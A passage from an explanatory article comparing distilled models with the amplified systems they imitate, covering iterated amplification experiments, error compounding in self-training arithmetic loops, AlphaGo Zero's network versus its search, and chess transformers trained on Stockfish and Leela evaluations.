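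X must learn to apply an unfamiliar permutation up to 63 times and name the right element out of 64. Christiano and colleagues expect that on realistic tasks, learning to decompose questions will still take fewer examples than learning to answer them, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it without help. They also expect decomposition to need far more examples than it did in these experiments, since imitating a person's decisions might take a good language model.

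Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on language models in *Divide-or-Conquer*. The teacher, GPT-3.5, split each question into up to three subquestions and then answered them. The researchers trained Vicuna, a much smaller model with 13 billion parameters, to take over either the splitting or the answering. The scores below are for students trained on the teacher's output without access to correct answers.

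| Splits the question | Solves it | School mathematics | Questions on a passage | Two-part factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, distilled | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, distilled | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The distilled splitter did about as well as the teacher. The distilled solver improved a lot at mathematics but remained 16 points behind the teacher, and on the other two sets training made it worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that solving depends on a large store of knowledge, while splitting is more abstract and needs only a few demonstrations. If they are right, the solver fell short largely because it lacked capacity.

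The comparison somewhat favours the splitter, because even untrained Vicuna was only 2 to 9 points behind the teacher at decomposition and so had little to learn. Wu and colleagues also measured final scores, not the number of examples each skill required. Their results support the view that decomposition is easier to distil, but they are weaker evidence of how many fewer examples it requires.

### How errors compound

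Small losses in distillation can become large ones when each student trains on answers built from its own earlier answers. Suppose that every question needs two subanswers from the depth below and that X adds a new error on 1% of questions at each depth. If errors are independent and H′ makes none, X's accuracy at depth d is

p_d = 0.99 × (p_{d−1})²

with p₀ = 1 for the lookups. This works out as 0.99 raised to the power 2ᵈ − 1. For permutation powering, these invented error rates would give:

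| Depth | Powers of σ | Amplified system | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 8–15 | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 16–31 | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 32–63 | 74.0% | 73.2% |

At depth 5, X's accuracy is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. At depth 10, it would answer about one in 29,000 questions correctly. As in the experiment, X is less accurate than the amplified system at each depth, and the amplified system is less accurate than X at the previous depth. But the losses in the experiment were evidently much smaller, since X did almost as well as a network trained on correct answers, which doesn't suffer from compounding errors.

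One likely reason is that X's error rate at the lower depths fell during training. X kept training on easy questions while it learned harder ones, and the loop kept replacing old answers with new ones. As X's answers for squares and cubes became reliable, the targets for fourth to seventh powers improved. Halving the error added at each depth to 0.5% would raise accuracy at depth 5 from 73% to 86%.

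X may also have learned to ignore some of the errors in its targets. The calculation assumes that a wrong target always makes X answer wrongly. But X is a single network that answers questions of every depth, and if its wrong targets are scattered at random, a general rule that fits the correct ones may still be easiest to learn. H also did some checking, returning a question mark instead of a guess when subanswers were inconsistent. The team excluded these question marks when deciding whether X was ready for larger problems. The experiment did not separate the effects of X's learning and H's checking.

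The assumption that errors are independent is also weak. If X answers every question about 1% of permutations incorrectly and every question about the rest correctly, its accuracy is 99% at every depth, because all the errors in a tree occur together. The effect of a single error also depends on the task. In permutation powering, a wrong intermediate element leads to a wrong answer unless a second error reverses it, because σ never sends two elements to the same place. In wildcard search, an error of +1 in one half of a sum can cancel an error of −1 in the other half.

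Errors that occur together do less harm to average accuracy but are harder to detect. Asking X the same question several times won't expose a mistake it makes every time. A student is also more likely to learn a consistent mistake than a random one, because a consistent mistake has a pattern.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that errors could also compound in one long chain of thought with the same steps as a tree of subquestions. The tree has the advantage that a subtask's working is discarded once it returns its answer, so a false start inside one branch can't confuse the others, though a wrong final answer from that branch still can.

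### Later loops on arithmetic

Zhang and Parkes (2023) built a similar loop with a 582-million-parameter language model in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*. They first trained it on correct examples of addition with up to six digits. It learned to give the sum directly and to write out one simplification step, which adds the last digits and leaves a problem one digit shorter. After that, the model generated all its own training data. It used the written steps to solve longer sums, then learned to answer those sums directly.

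Earlier attempts at such methods had usually failed within a few rounds, as each model learned its predecessor's mistakes and added more. Zhang and Parkes call this error avalanching. To slow it down, they had the model simplify a problem five times, guess the answer after each simplification, and take a majority vote of the five guesses. A mistake in the fourth simplification could not affect the first three guesses. They also solved every sum as both a + b and b + a, and discarded it if the answers differed.

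The loop ran for 22 rounds before accumulated errors stopped the training. The final model scored 98% or more on sums of up to 29 digits without writing any intermediate steps, but its score fell to 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and 2% at 34. The distilled model had an easier job than X in one respect, because it wrote its answer one character at a time and so got more forward passes for a longer sum, while X had the same nine layers for both σ² and σ⁶³.

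In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues removed the slow solver. Their small model answered problems slightly longer than any it had trained on, then trained on those answers. With the digits written in reverse order, this took it from 16-digit addition to almost perfect 100-digit addition without any checks on its answers.

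Addition in the usual order collapsed after a few rounds. The model's most common mistake was to leave out digits, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. Accuracy then stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. For multiplication with written steps, they trained five models and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. The models averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. This voting is a simple form of amplification, and it works only if the models make different mistakes.

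Lee and colleagues also added errors deliberately. Dropping digits or changing the last few by one did more damage in later rounds than replacing an answer with a random number of the same length, which fits the idea that patterned mistakes are easier to learn. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5. It did not correct the mistakes already in its training data, and its accuracy on those problems fell as training continued, but it could still learn longer sums. Lee and colleagues kept every earlier answer in the training set, whereas Christiano and colleagues discarded old answers and generated new ones. This may have made the 2018 loop less vulnerable to early mistakes.

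### Fixed sizes, known decompositions and covered questions

The 2018 experiments only tested problems up to size 64, so they don't show that the distilled model, X, would match the amplified system on larger ones. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) warn that it is not generally possible to distil an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. Their example is long multiplication, which a small network can't learn to do in one call for large integers, even when trained on correct answers. At the time, they knew of no paper besides the 2018 one that had implemented the full method.

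Evans and colleagues also note that Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each task, and that every task split into smaller instances of the same problem. Few real questions split this way. The experiments used a program that could already split each question, so they provide no evidence that people can split hard problems or that a network could learn from people how to do it.

*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) provides some evidence that people can. Its procedure for answering questions about scientific papers used a language model to find relevant paragraphs and gave the model worked examples. The procedure answered 69% of a sample of questions correctly, compared with 38% for a simpler method that used only the top-ranked paragraph. The same approach had already worked best on another kind of question. But the paper describes nearly all decompositions up to then as "fairly simple",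 even those that made hundreds of calls.

The method also requires X to practise every kind of subquestion that the amplified system will ask. Christiano and colleagues arranged this by hand, giving each of the five depths an equal share of the questions. If they had drawn the exponent evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have had depth 5 and only about 3% would have been squares or cubes, on which all the higher powers depend.

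Nobody could set the proportions so neatly for an open-ended task. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, comparing two designs for a public transport system leads to questions about costs, then about how to weigh present costs against future ones, and then about the interest rate on the city's debt. If the training questions cover bus routes but not interest rates, X will estimate borrowing costs badly, and the amplified system will use those estimates in the answers that X learns from next.

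## Go and chess networks against their own search

Board games make it easy to compare a distilled model with the amplified system it imitates, because both can play the same opponents and earn a rating. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a search that repeatedly called the same network. The network became very strong but remained far weaker than the search. Christiano and colleagues later used a similar loop, with subquestions in place of moves, and their distilled models nearly matched the amplified systems they imitated.

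### Tree search as amplification

The network takes a Go position and returns a policy, which gives every move a probability, and a value, which estimates the outcome from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A player without search makes the move with the highest probability.

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It adds one position to the tree in each simulation:

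1. From the current position, follow the most promising move at every step until the path leaves the tree.
2. Run the network once on the new position to get its policy and value.
3. Go back along the path and update the average value of each move on it.

The most promising move *a* in position *s* is the one with the highest score on

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found so far after playing *a*, P is the policy's probability for *a*, N is the number of times the search has tried a move, and k is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

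Suppose k is 1.5 and the search has run 100 simulations on a position with three possible moves:

| Move | Policy | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 35 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The next simulation tries B, although the network rated A higher. Perhaps A wins some stones but allows a strong reply that is easier to see once it is on the board.

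AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training. The network evaluated positions in batches of eight, so one decision could take as many as 200 batches in a row, each passing through about 80 layers in the largest version. The search used far more total computation than the network alone, and a much longer sequence of steps.

### Visit counts as the training target

The search converts its visit counts into a probability for each move:

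π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

With the temperature τ at 1, this is each move's share of the visits. If the search above ends with 160 visits to A, 600 to B and 40 to C, the target is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The program plays both sides of the game to the end and records the winner as z, which is 1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost. Training then reduces the loss

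L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v and p are the network's value and policy. The first term trains the value to predict the winner. The second is the cross-entropy with soft targets, and it distils the search into the policy. The third discourages large weights θ. In the example, the second term is 1.12 for the original policy and falls to a minimum of 0.69 when the policy matches the visit shares.

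The search provides a richer target than a tree of subquestions that returns a single answer, though it is slightly unclear how rich the target was in practice. After the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero always played the most visited move. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *ELF OpenGo*, an open reimplementation of the method, that the original papers don't specify whether the training targets also narrowed to one move at that point. In their own version, they used every move's share of the search visits as the target throughout the game.

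Go also gives the network information that doesn't come from its own search. A reader commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that each game eventually has a winner, which stops the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Most questions that people would want to ask an amplified system have no such outcome to check the answers against.

### AlphaGo Zero's two ratings

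DeepMind trained the largest version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. It then held a tournament with five seconds per move, in which one player used the network without any search.

| Program | Known for | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
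| AlphaGo Fan | Beating the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | | 3,055 |

If two players' ratings differ by Δ points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. A 200-point gap gives the weaker player 24%. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* instead of 10, but their statement that 200 points means a 75% chance of winning fits only base 10.) The gap of 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its own network gives the network about one win in 211,000 games.

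Nobody has tested that figure, and it would be a mistake to take it literally. It comes from a curve fitted to many results, with players of intermediate strength linking the top of the scale to the bottom. The formula works for a smaller gap. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies a score of 87%, and it won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with longer thinking times. For a very large gap, a small error in the fit could change the odds many times over. Silver and colleagues also used results against human players, because ratings based only on AlphaGo's games against itself are unrealistically high.

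*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the contribution of search at around 2,000 Elo points. That figure is correct for the tournament but overstates the gap between the student and its teacher, because the teacher had less time to search. The searches that produced the training targets took about 0.4 seconds each, while the tournament allowed 12.5 times as long, or about 3.6 doublings. Tian and colleagues found that each doubling of simulations added roughly 200 points to their final model's rating. If the same held for AlphaGo Zero, the teacher was about 730 points weaker than the tournament player, and the student trailed the teacher by about 1,400 points.

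The network alone was also only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 37%. Two years later, a single forward pass could play nearly as well as an earlier amplified system. Distillation was only part of the reason, since AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network design and learned from its own games instead of starting with human ones.

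### A chess run from 2026

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured the gap at several amounts of search. Braun trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from random weights, using the method of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. Training took 2.5 days on a machine with eight graphics processors, which cost $43.20 to rent. The network then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, with the engine's search held at fixed sizes.

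| Simulations per move | Elo rating | 95% interval | Lead over the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 1,267 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 1,456 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 1,593 |

Half of the total gain came from the first 100 simulations. The last tenfold increase added only 137 points, although the comparison is slightly unfair to the deepest search. To save time, that search followed 16 paths at once, so it chose each path with less information. The ratings are also less certain than the intervals suggest, because the intervals leave out error that comes from the choice of opponent. Braun tested each setting against two strengths of Stockfish, and at 100 simulations the two resulting ratings were 128 points apart.

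Braun's schedule raised the number of simulations per search from 300 to 800 during training, and the version he tested came from the 600-simulation stage, so the network never trained on searches of 100,000 simulations. Interpolating between the measured ratings puts a 600-simulation player at about 2,820. Slightly different versions of the network were rated between 2,658 and 2,714 at 400 simulations, which roughly agrees with that estimate. The student therefore trailed its actual teacher by about 1,160 rating points, which implies a score of about one point in 800 games against it.

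A gap this size can arise even if the network usually picks good moves. Braun's training games lasted about 52 moves per player. If a network blundered on just 2% of its moves, it would blunder at least once in 65% of such games, and one blunder is enough to lose to a strong opponent. For the same reason, a network's agreement with its teacher is a poor guide to its strength. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the 20-block AlphaGo Zero. When both used search, AlphaGo Zero still beat it within its own first day of training.

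Braun also distilled the results of past searches into a student with 470,000 parameters, while the full network has 13.4 times as many. He tested the student only with search, and it reached 2,697 at 10,000 simulations and 2,873 at 100,000. Even at 100,000, it was no stronger than the full network at 1,000.

Small networks run faster, but Braun found that the extra speed made up for less of their lost strength than their size suggests. Another student, 13.2 times smaller than its teacher, trailed by 291 points when both ran 64 simulations. In the time the teacher took to run 64, the student could run only 186, and it still trailed by 166 points. It matched the teacher at 850 simulations, the number it could have run in that time if speed depended only on the network's arithmetic.

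### Why search restores the gap

If training succeeds in the earlier example, the network ranks B first before any search. The next search can then spend most of its simulations on what happens after B instead of on finding B, and it may find a weakness several moves later. A better policy output directs the search to better moves, and a better value output makes the evaluation of the resulting positions more accurate.

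Braun's measurements during training fit this account. The network improved both when playing alone and when using 64 simulations per move. The gap between the two can change, and it would disappear in a game as simple as noughts and crosses. In chess and Go, search has so far continued to correct many of the network's errors after each improvement.

Doubling the simulations still made Tian and colleagues' final model much stronger, and they concluded that the network's capacity limited their program. That gain alone doesn't establish the cause, because search will help any network that makes mistakes, whatever the reason for them. Braun continued training with a larger network, which matched the smaller one's strength but did not surpass it, though he ran this test only briefly.

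A comparison by Silver and colleagues is more informative because they kept the training games fixed. Replacing a 12-layer network with a 20-block residual network, in which each block adds a correction to the previous block's output, improved the program by over 600 points. The student's design mattered, but the new network was both deeper and easier to train, so the result doesn't separate the effect of serial depth from that of capacity.

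When Braun trained small student networks on a larger network's direct predictions, increasing the training data from one million to six million positions helped more than changing the student's size within the small range he tried.

The targets were also imperfect. With 600 simulations, Braun's search chose the same best move as a 10,000-simulation search in only 72.4% of positions. To improve the targets, he trained a controller to give more simulations to positions where they would bring the target closer to that of a deep search. The targets moved closer for about the same total effort, but the resulting players were 60 to 100 points weaker. Braun tentatively suggests that a target can be close to that of a deep search and still add little to what the network has already learned.

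### Ladders and long forced sequences

In Go, a ladder is a sequence where one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending the group to escape. Every move is forced, and the stones zigzag diagonally, sometimes across the whole board. The group is captured when it runs into the edge, unless it first reaches a friendly stone in its path. Human players learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than other basic ideas, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

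Tian and colleagues tested their program on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. It learned them slowly and never fully mastered them. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped, but the program still made mistakes. An earlier version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, yet its estimate of its own position sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues link these drops to weaknesses such as ladders.

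A ladder's path is predictable, so a network could in principle judge one by checking whether a stone lies on the diagonal, instead of reading it move by move, which can take dozens of steps. Failure on ladders therefore doesn't necessarily show that a network has too little serial depth. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks. One used only convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring points. The other included three transformer blocks, which can compare any two points on the board directly. The team trained both networks on human games, froze them, and then trained a small extra output on each to predict whether a ladder would succeed. The convolutional network was right 59% of the time and the mixed network 80%.

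With the same number of blocks, the mixed network evidently held much more information about ladders. This doesn't rule out a depth limit, because comparing distant points directly also saves the many layers that convolutions need to carry information across the board. Half of the ladders in the test succeeded, but Ju and colleagues counted uncertain predictions as wrong, so the 59% is a little further from guessing than it looks.

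Search cannot always correct a network's systematic errors. Ju and colleagues cite an attacking program that beat KataGo, a leading Go program with search, in over 90% of games by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. If the network consistently misjudges such rings, a search that relies on its values will average the same mistake over thousands of positions, and the training targets will contain it too. The attack beat Ju and colleagues' mixed network in 24% of test games and the convolutional one in 70%.

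### Exchanging search for training

More training can replace some of the search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes experiments by Jones, who trained AlphaZero-style players for Hex, a board game in which each side tries to connect opposite edges. Their Elo ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size. Jones (2021) also found that a player trained with ten times as much compute could use about one-fifteenth as much search without getting weaker.

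Later estimates for language models are similar. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, and concludes that using 10 times more compute to answer a question often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach the same score, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). The close match with Hex is partly a coincidence, because models with less training compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

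These rates allow a rough estimate of the training compute Braun's network would need to match its teacher without search. Replacing 600 simulations would take about 230 times as much training compute at Jones's rate, and between 25 and 600 times as much at Forethought's. This is a long extrapolation from other games and tasks. Training the same network for longer would probably not be enough. In one continuation of Braun's run, the average rating rose by only 3 points between the first and second halves of a nine-hour stretch. Most of the extra compute would have to go into a larger network and better training games. The larger network would use more compute per move, so removing the search would reduce compute at playing time by less than a factor of 600.

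## A chess transformer trained on a search engine's evaluations

AlphaGo Zero and Braun's chess network learned from their own search, so the teacher changed whenever the student improved. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, a separate chess engine that labelled the data and stayed the same throughout. The largest transformer solved 95% of a set of chess puzzles but remained about 400 rating points weaker than Stockfish.

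### From engine scores to moves

The team took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish then evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to run one after another.

Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted a score of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning:

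w = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c))

An advantage of one pawn converts to a win percentage of 59%, three pawns to 75% and ten pawns to 97.5%. The range from 0 to 100% is divided into 128 equal bins. The student receives a position and one possible move, and learns to predict which bin the engine's evaluation falls into. The training target also gives some probability to neighbouring bins, so a small error is penalised less than a large one.

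To choose a move, the student evaluates each legal move separately, averages over the bins to get an expected chance of winning, and plays the move with the highest one. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one decision takes about 30 forward passes. The student is therefore itself a small amplified system, equivalent to a search one move deep. But the passes don't depend on one another, so the longest chain of sequential steps is still one pass through the network, which has 16 layers in the largest student.

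The student also had a little help from Stockfish during play. Every forced mate Stockfish found counted as a 100% chance of winning, so the student's scores did not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans. When the student's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also scored them that high, Stockfish chose among them.

### The student against its teacher

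Ruoss and colleagues compared their students with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. In the table, "policy" means playing the network's preferred move after one pass, and "value" means evaluating the position after every legal move. Each pair of players played 400 games.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
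| Student, 136 million | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per board | 2,935 | 100.0% |

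The largest student was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which implies that the student would score about 8.5% against it. The teacher was a version of Stockfish that had to divide its time equally among all the legal moves. Another version, which used about the same time per position but could concentrate on the most promising lines, was rated 224 points above the teacher and 636 above the student.

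Puzzle scores understate the gap between the largest student and AlphaZero with search. The two solved almost the same share of puzzles, yet AlphaZero was 171 points stronger. A likely reason is that one blunder can lose a whole game, as with Braun's network. Strong players who reviewed the student's games found that, in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical mistake explained the result. Memorised puzzles can't explain the student's puzzle score, because only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data.

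The student averaged 57 milliseconds per move, while its teacher took about 1.5 seconds. This advantage looks less impressive next to Leela, whose search took 116 milliseconds and played 559 points stronger than the student. Leela's policy network took 4.3 milliseconds and played about as well as the student. The comparison isn't controlled, since Leela also takes the preceding moves as input and has a network designed for chess.

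### Why 2,895 is on a different scale

The best-known result is the student's Lichess rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. That rating comes from 174 fast games against only humans. When the same student played mainly against other programs, its rating was 2,299, and the team used that figure to set the tournament scale. The teacher's rating of 2,711 is on the tournament scale, so comparing it with 2,895 doesn't show that the student overtook the teacher.

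Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and the student has to finish the game. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also exploit the student's tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

Other tests gave the same network different ratings. *CHSM8* (2026) rated it at 2,505 from games against a weakened version of Stockfish, and rated the 136-million-parameter student higher, at 2,584. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) rated the same method at 2,926 on a scale based on published engine ratings. The gap can be measured only between players rated on the same scale.

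### Size, depth, data and labels

The three main students allow a rough comparison of width with depth. The two smaller ones both have 8 layers, but the 136-million-parameter network is four times as wide and scored 234 points higher, so capacity limited the smallest student. The largest student is as wide as the 136-million-parameter network but has 16 layers. Doubling the depth also doubled the number of parameters, yet it added only 40 points, and in the *CHSM8* test the deeper network was weaker.

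Ruoss and colleagues also varied depth while holding the number of parameters fixed. These small networks trained on one million games:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The researchers reasoned that a transformer might spread the steps of a search across its layers, so a deeper one could look further ahead. Eight layers did much better than two, but adding more hardly helped. This doesn't show that 16 layers are enough for chess, because each deeper network had to be narrower to keep the same size. The four-layer network's poor result also suggests that individual training runs were unreliable, so differences of one or two points mean little.

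More data helped networks of every size. Networks of 7 million parameters or more began to memorise their training positions when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on a million. The main training set included each position once. When the team instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, probably because the student kept seeing the same openings.

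Better engine evaluations made no clear difference to the student's puzzle accuracy, which stayed between 83% and 86% when Stockfish's time was raised from 50 to 500 milliseconds per move. The test used only a small student, which may have been unable to learn the finer distinctions.

The type of label had a large effect. The next table compares students that learned to predict the value of each move, the value of each position, or only the engine's best move. Ratings are relative to the best-move student in each column.

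| Training target | Passes per decision | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | About 30 | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | About 30 | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One game supplies about 30 times as many move values as best moves. When both students trained on the same number of examples, the advantage of learning move values fell by about half, so much of it came from having more data. The remaining 250-point advantage could come from richer labels or from the extra passes, because the two students differ in both.

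The Leela and AlphaZero results help separate these two explanations. Evaluating every move instead of playing the policy's first choice added 126 points to Leela's network and 215 to AlphaZero's. Both policies had been trained on soft targets, the search's full distribution over moves. The extra passes may therefore account for much of the 250 points, and best-move labels for some of the rest. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the engine's full distribution would largely close the gap between best-move and value students, but they did not test this.

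They were also unsure whether larger models would ever match Stockfish. Even their largest student fell well short, and extra depth had stopped helping, so they suggested that better architectures, optimisation or data augmentation might be needed. Their evidence that scale isn't enough is fairly weak, because they stopped at 270 million parameters and their larger models were still improving. But later results support their suggestion about architecture.

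### Better networks and larger ones

A bishop can cross the whole chessboard in one move, so opposite corners can be closely connected. The students described above read the board as a line of text and learned a separate label for each place in the line, which doesn't directly describe how any two squares are related. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) used an encoding that can learn a separate relationship for each pair of squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) let these relationships change with the position of the pieces. In networks of about 4 million parameters, this added 83 points over a simple encoding that gives each square its own label.

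Both teams distilled Leela's search instead of Stockfish's evaluations. Both also fixed the 270-million-parameter student's rating at 2,299, so their results are roughly comparable with the original ratings.

| Student | Passes per decision | Elo | Points below the Stockfish teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | About 30 | 2,299 | 412 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243 million | 1 | 2,347 | 364 |
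| The same network | About 30 | 2,385 | 326 |
| Monroe and colleagues, 191 million | 1 | 2,374 | 337 |
| The same network | About 30 | 2,466 | 245 |

The 2026 network narrowed the gap by 75 points when choosing a move in one pass and by 167 when evaluating every move. The one-pass version used about 1/56 as much computation as the original student. The last column is approximate because the new students never played that Stockfish teacher and the 2026 ratings have a margin of error of about 36 points.

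Architecture probably explains only part of the improvement. Monroe and Chalmers trained their network on 500 million self-play games, 50 times as many as Ruoss and colleagues used. The new students also had a different teacher, a Leela search of 600 positions per move. If that teacher was at least as strong as the 400-simulation Leela in the original tournament, the 2026 student trailed it by at least 480 points when using one pass and at least 390 when evaluating every move.

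A larger model did not narrow the gap in the one direct comparison. Schultz and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer to list the legal moves with their values and then name the best one. Its rating was 2,923, about the same as the 2,926 they measured for the earlier, much smaller student. The larger model also had to learn three other games and keep track of the board on its own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Adding search raised its rating to 2,988 with 100 simulations and to 3,209 with 2,000.

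They also trained the model to write out a small search tree within a single call. In one position, it first preferred moving the queen to d6, then examined the replies and found the only winning move, a capture on g6. The model played better when it used more tokens on the tree. Because this student model writes out the steps of the search, it loses some of the speed that distillation is supposed to provide.

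### Unfamiliar positions and rules

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter student on Stockfish's best moves. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions with unusual sets of pieces from the data, such as three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the student on positions like these.

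The student learned the rules more reliably than it learned to choose good moves. It chose a legal move in every ordinary test position and in about 97% of the unusual ones, but its agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56% in ordinary positions to about 30% in unusual ones. On artificial boards with as many as 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice. Its performance dropped much less on puzzles with unusual pieces, of which it solved 54.7%, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

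Chess960 keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless. In a standard chess tournament, the student finished 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2 out of 20. In Chess960 it finished 124 points below it, a relative loss of about 240 points. On Lichess, where the student also played people, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, while an engine searches the same way from any starting position.

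Schultz and colleagues' tournaments suggest the same. The earlier student trailed full-strength Stockfish by 620 points in standard chess and by 845 in Chess960. Their own model had trained on Chess960 positions, but its gap still grew from 623 points to 775. Training on these positions evidently helped, but search handled the change better than either student.

Mészáros and colleagues' student model did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished below all five weakened versions of an engine built for such variants. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black, although its training had never rewarded capturing every pawn.

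### Training a student to predict what follows

An evaluation gives the student a score for a move but not the line of play behind it. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes part of that line in the training target. Its diffusion model predicts Stockfish's next move, the position it leads to, the best reply and so on, up to four moves. The model starts with the whole sequence blank and fills it in over 20 rounds, keeping its most confident guesses and revising the others.

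The student trained to predict the future reached 1,995 Elo with 100,000 training games. A best-move student of the same design reached 1,467, a move-value student 1,521, and their Stockfish teacher 2,689. Predicting the future closed 528 points of the 1,222-point gap between the best-move student and the teacher. The networks had about 7 million parameters and trained on one-hundredth of the games that Ruoss and colleagues used, so the advantage might shrink at a larger scale.

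Ye and colleagues then changed what the model learned to predict beyond its next move, using 10,000 games:

| Additional prediction | Agreement with Stockfish's next move |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

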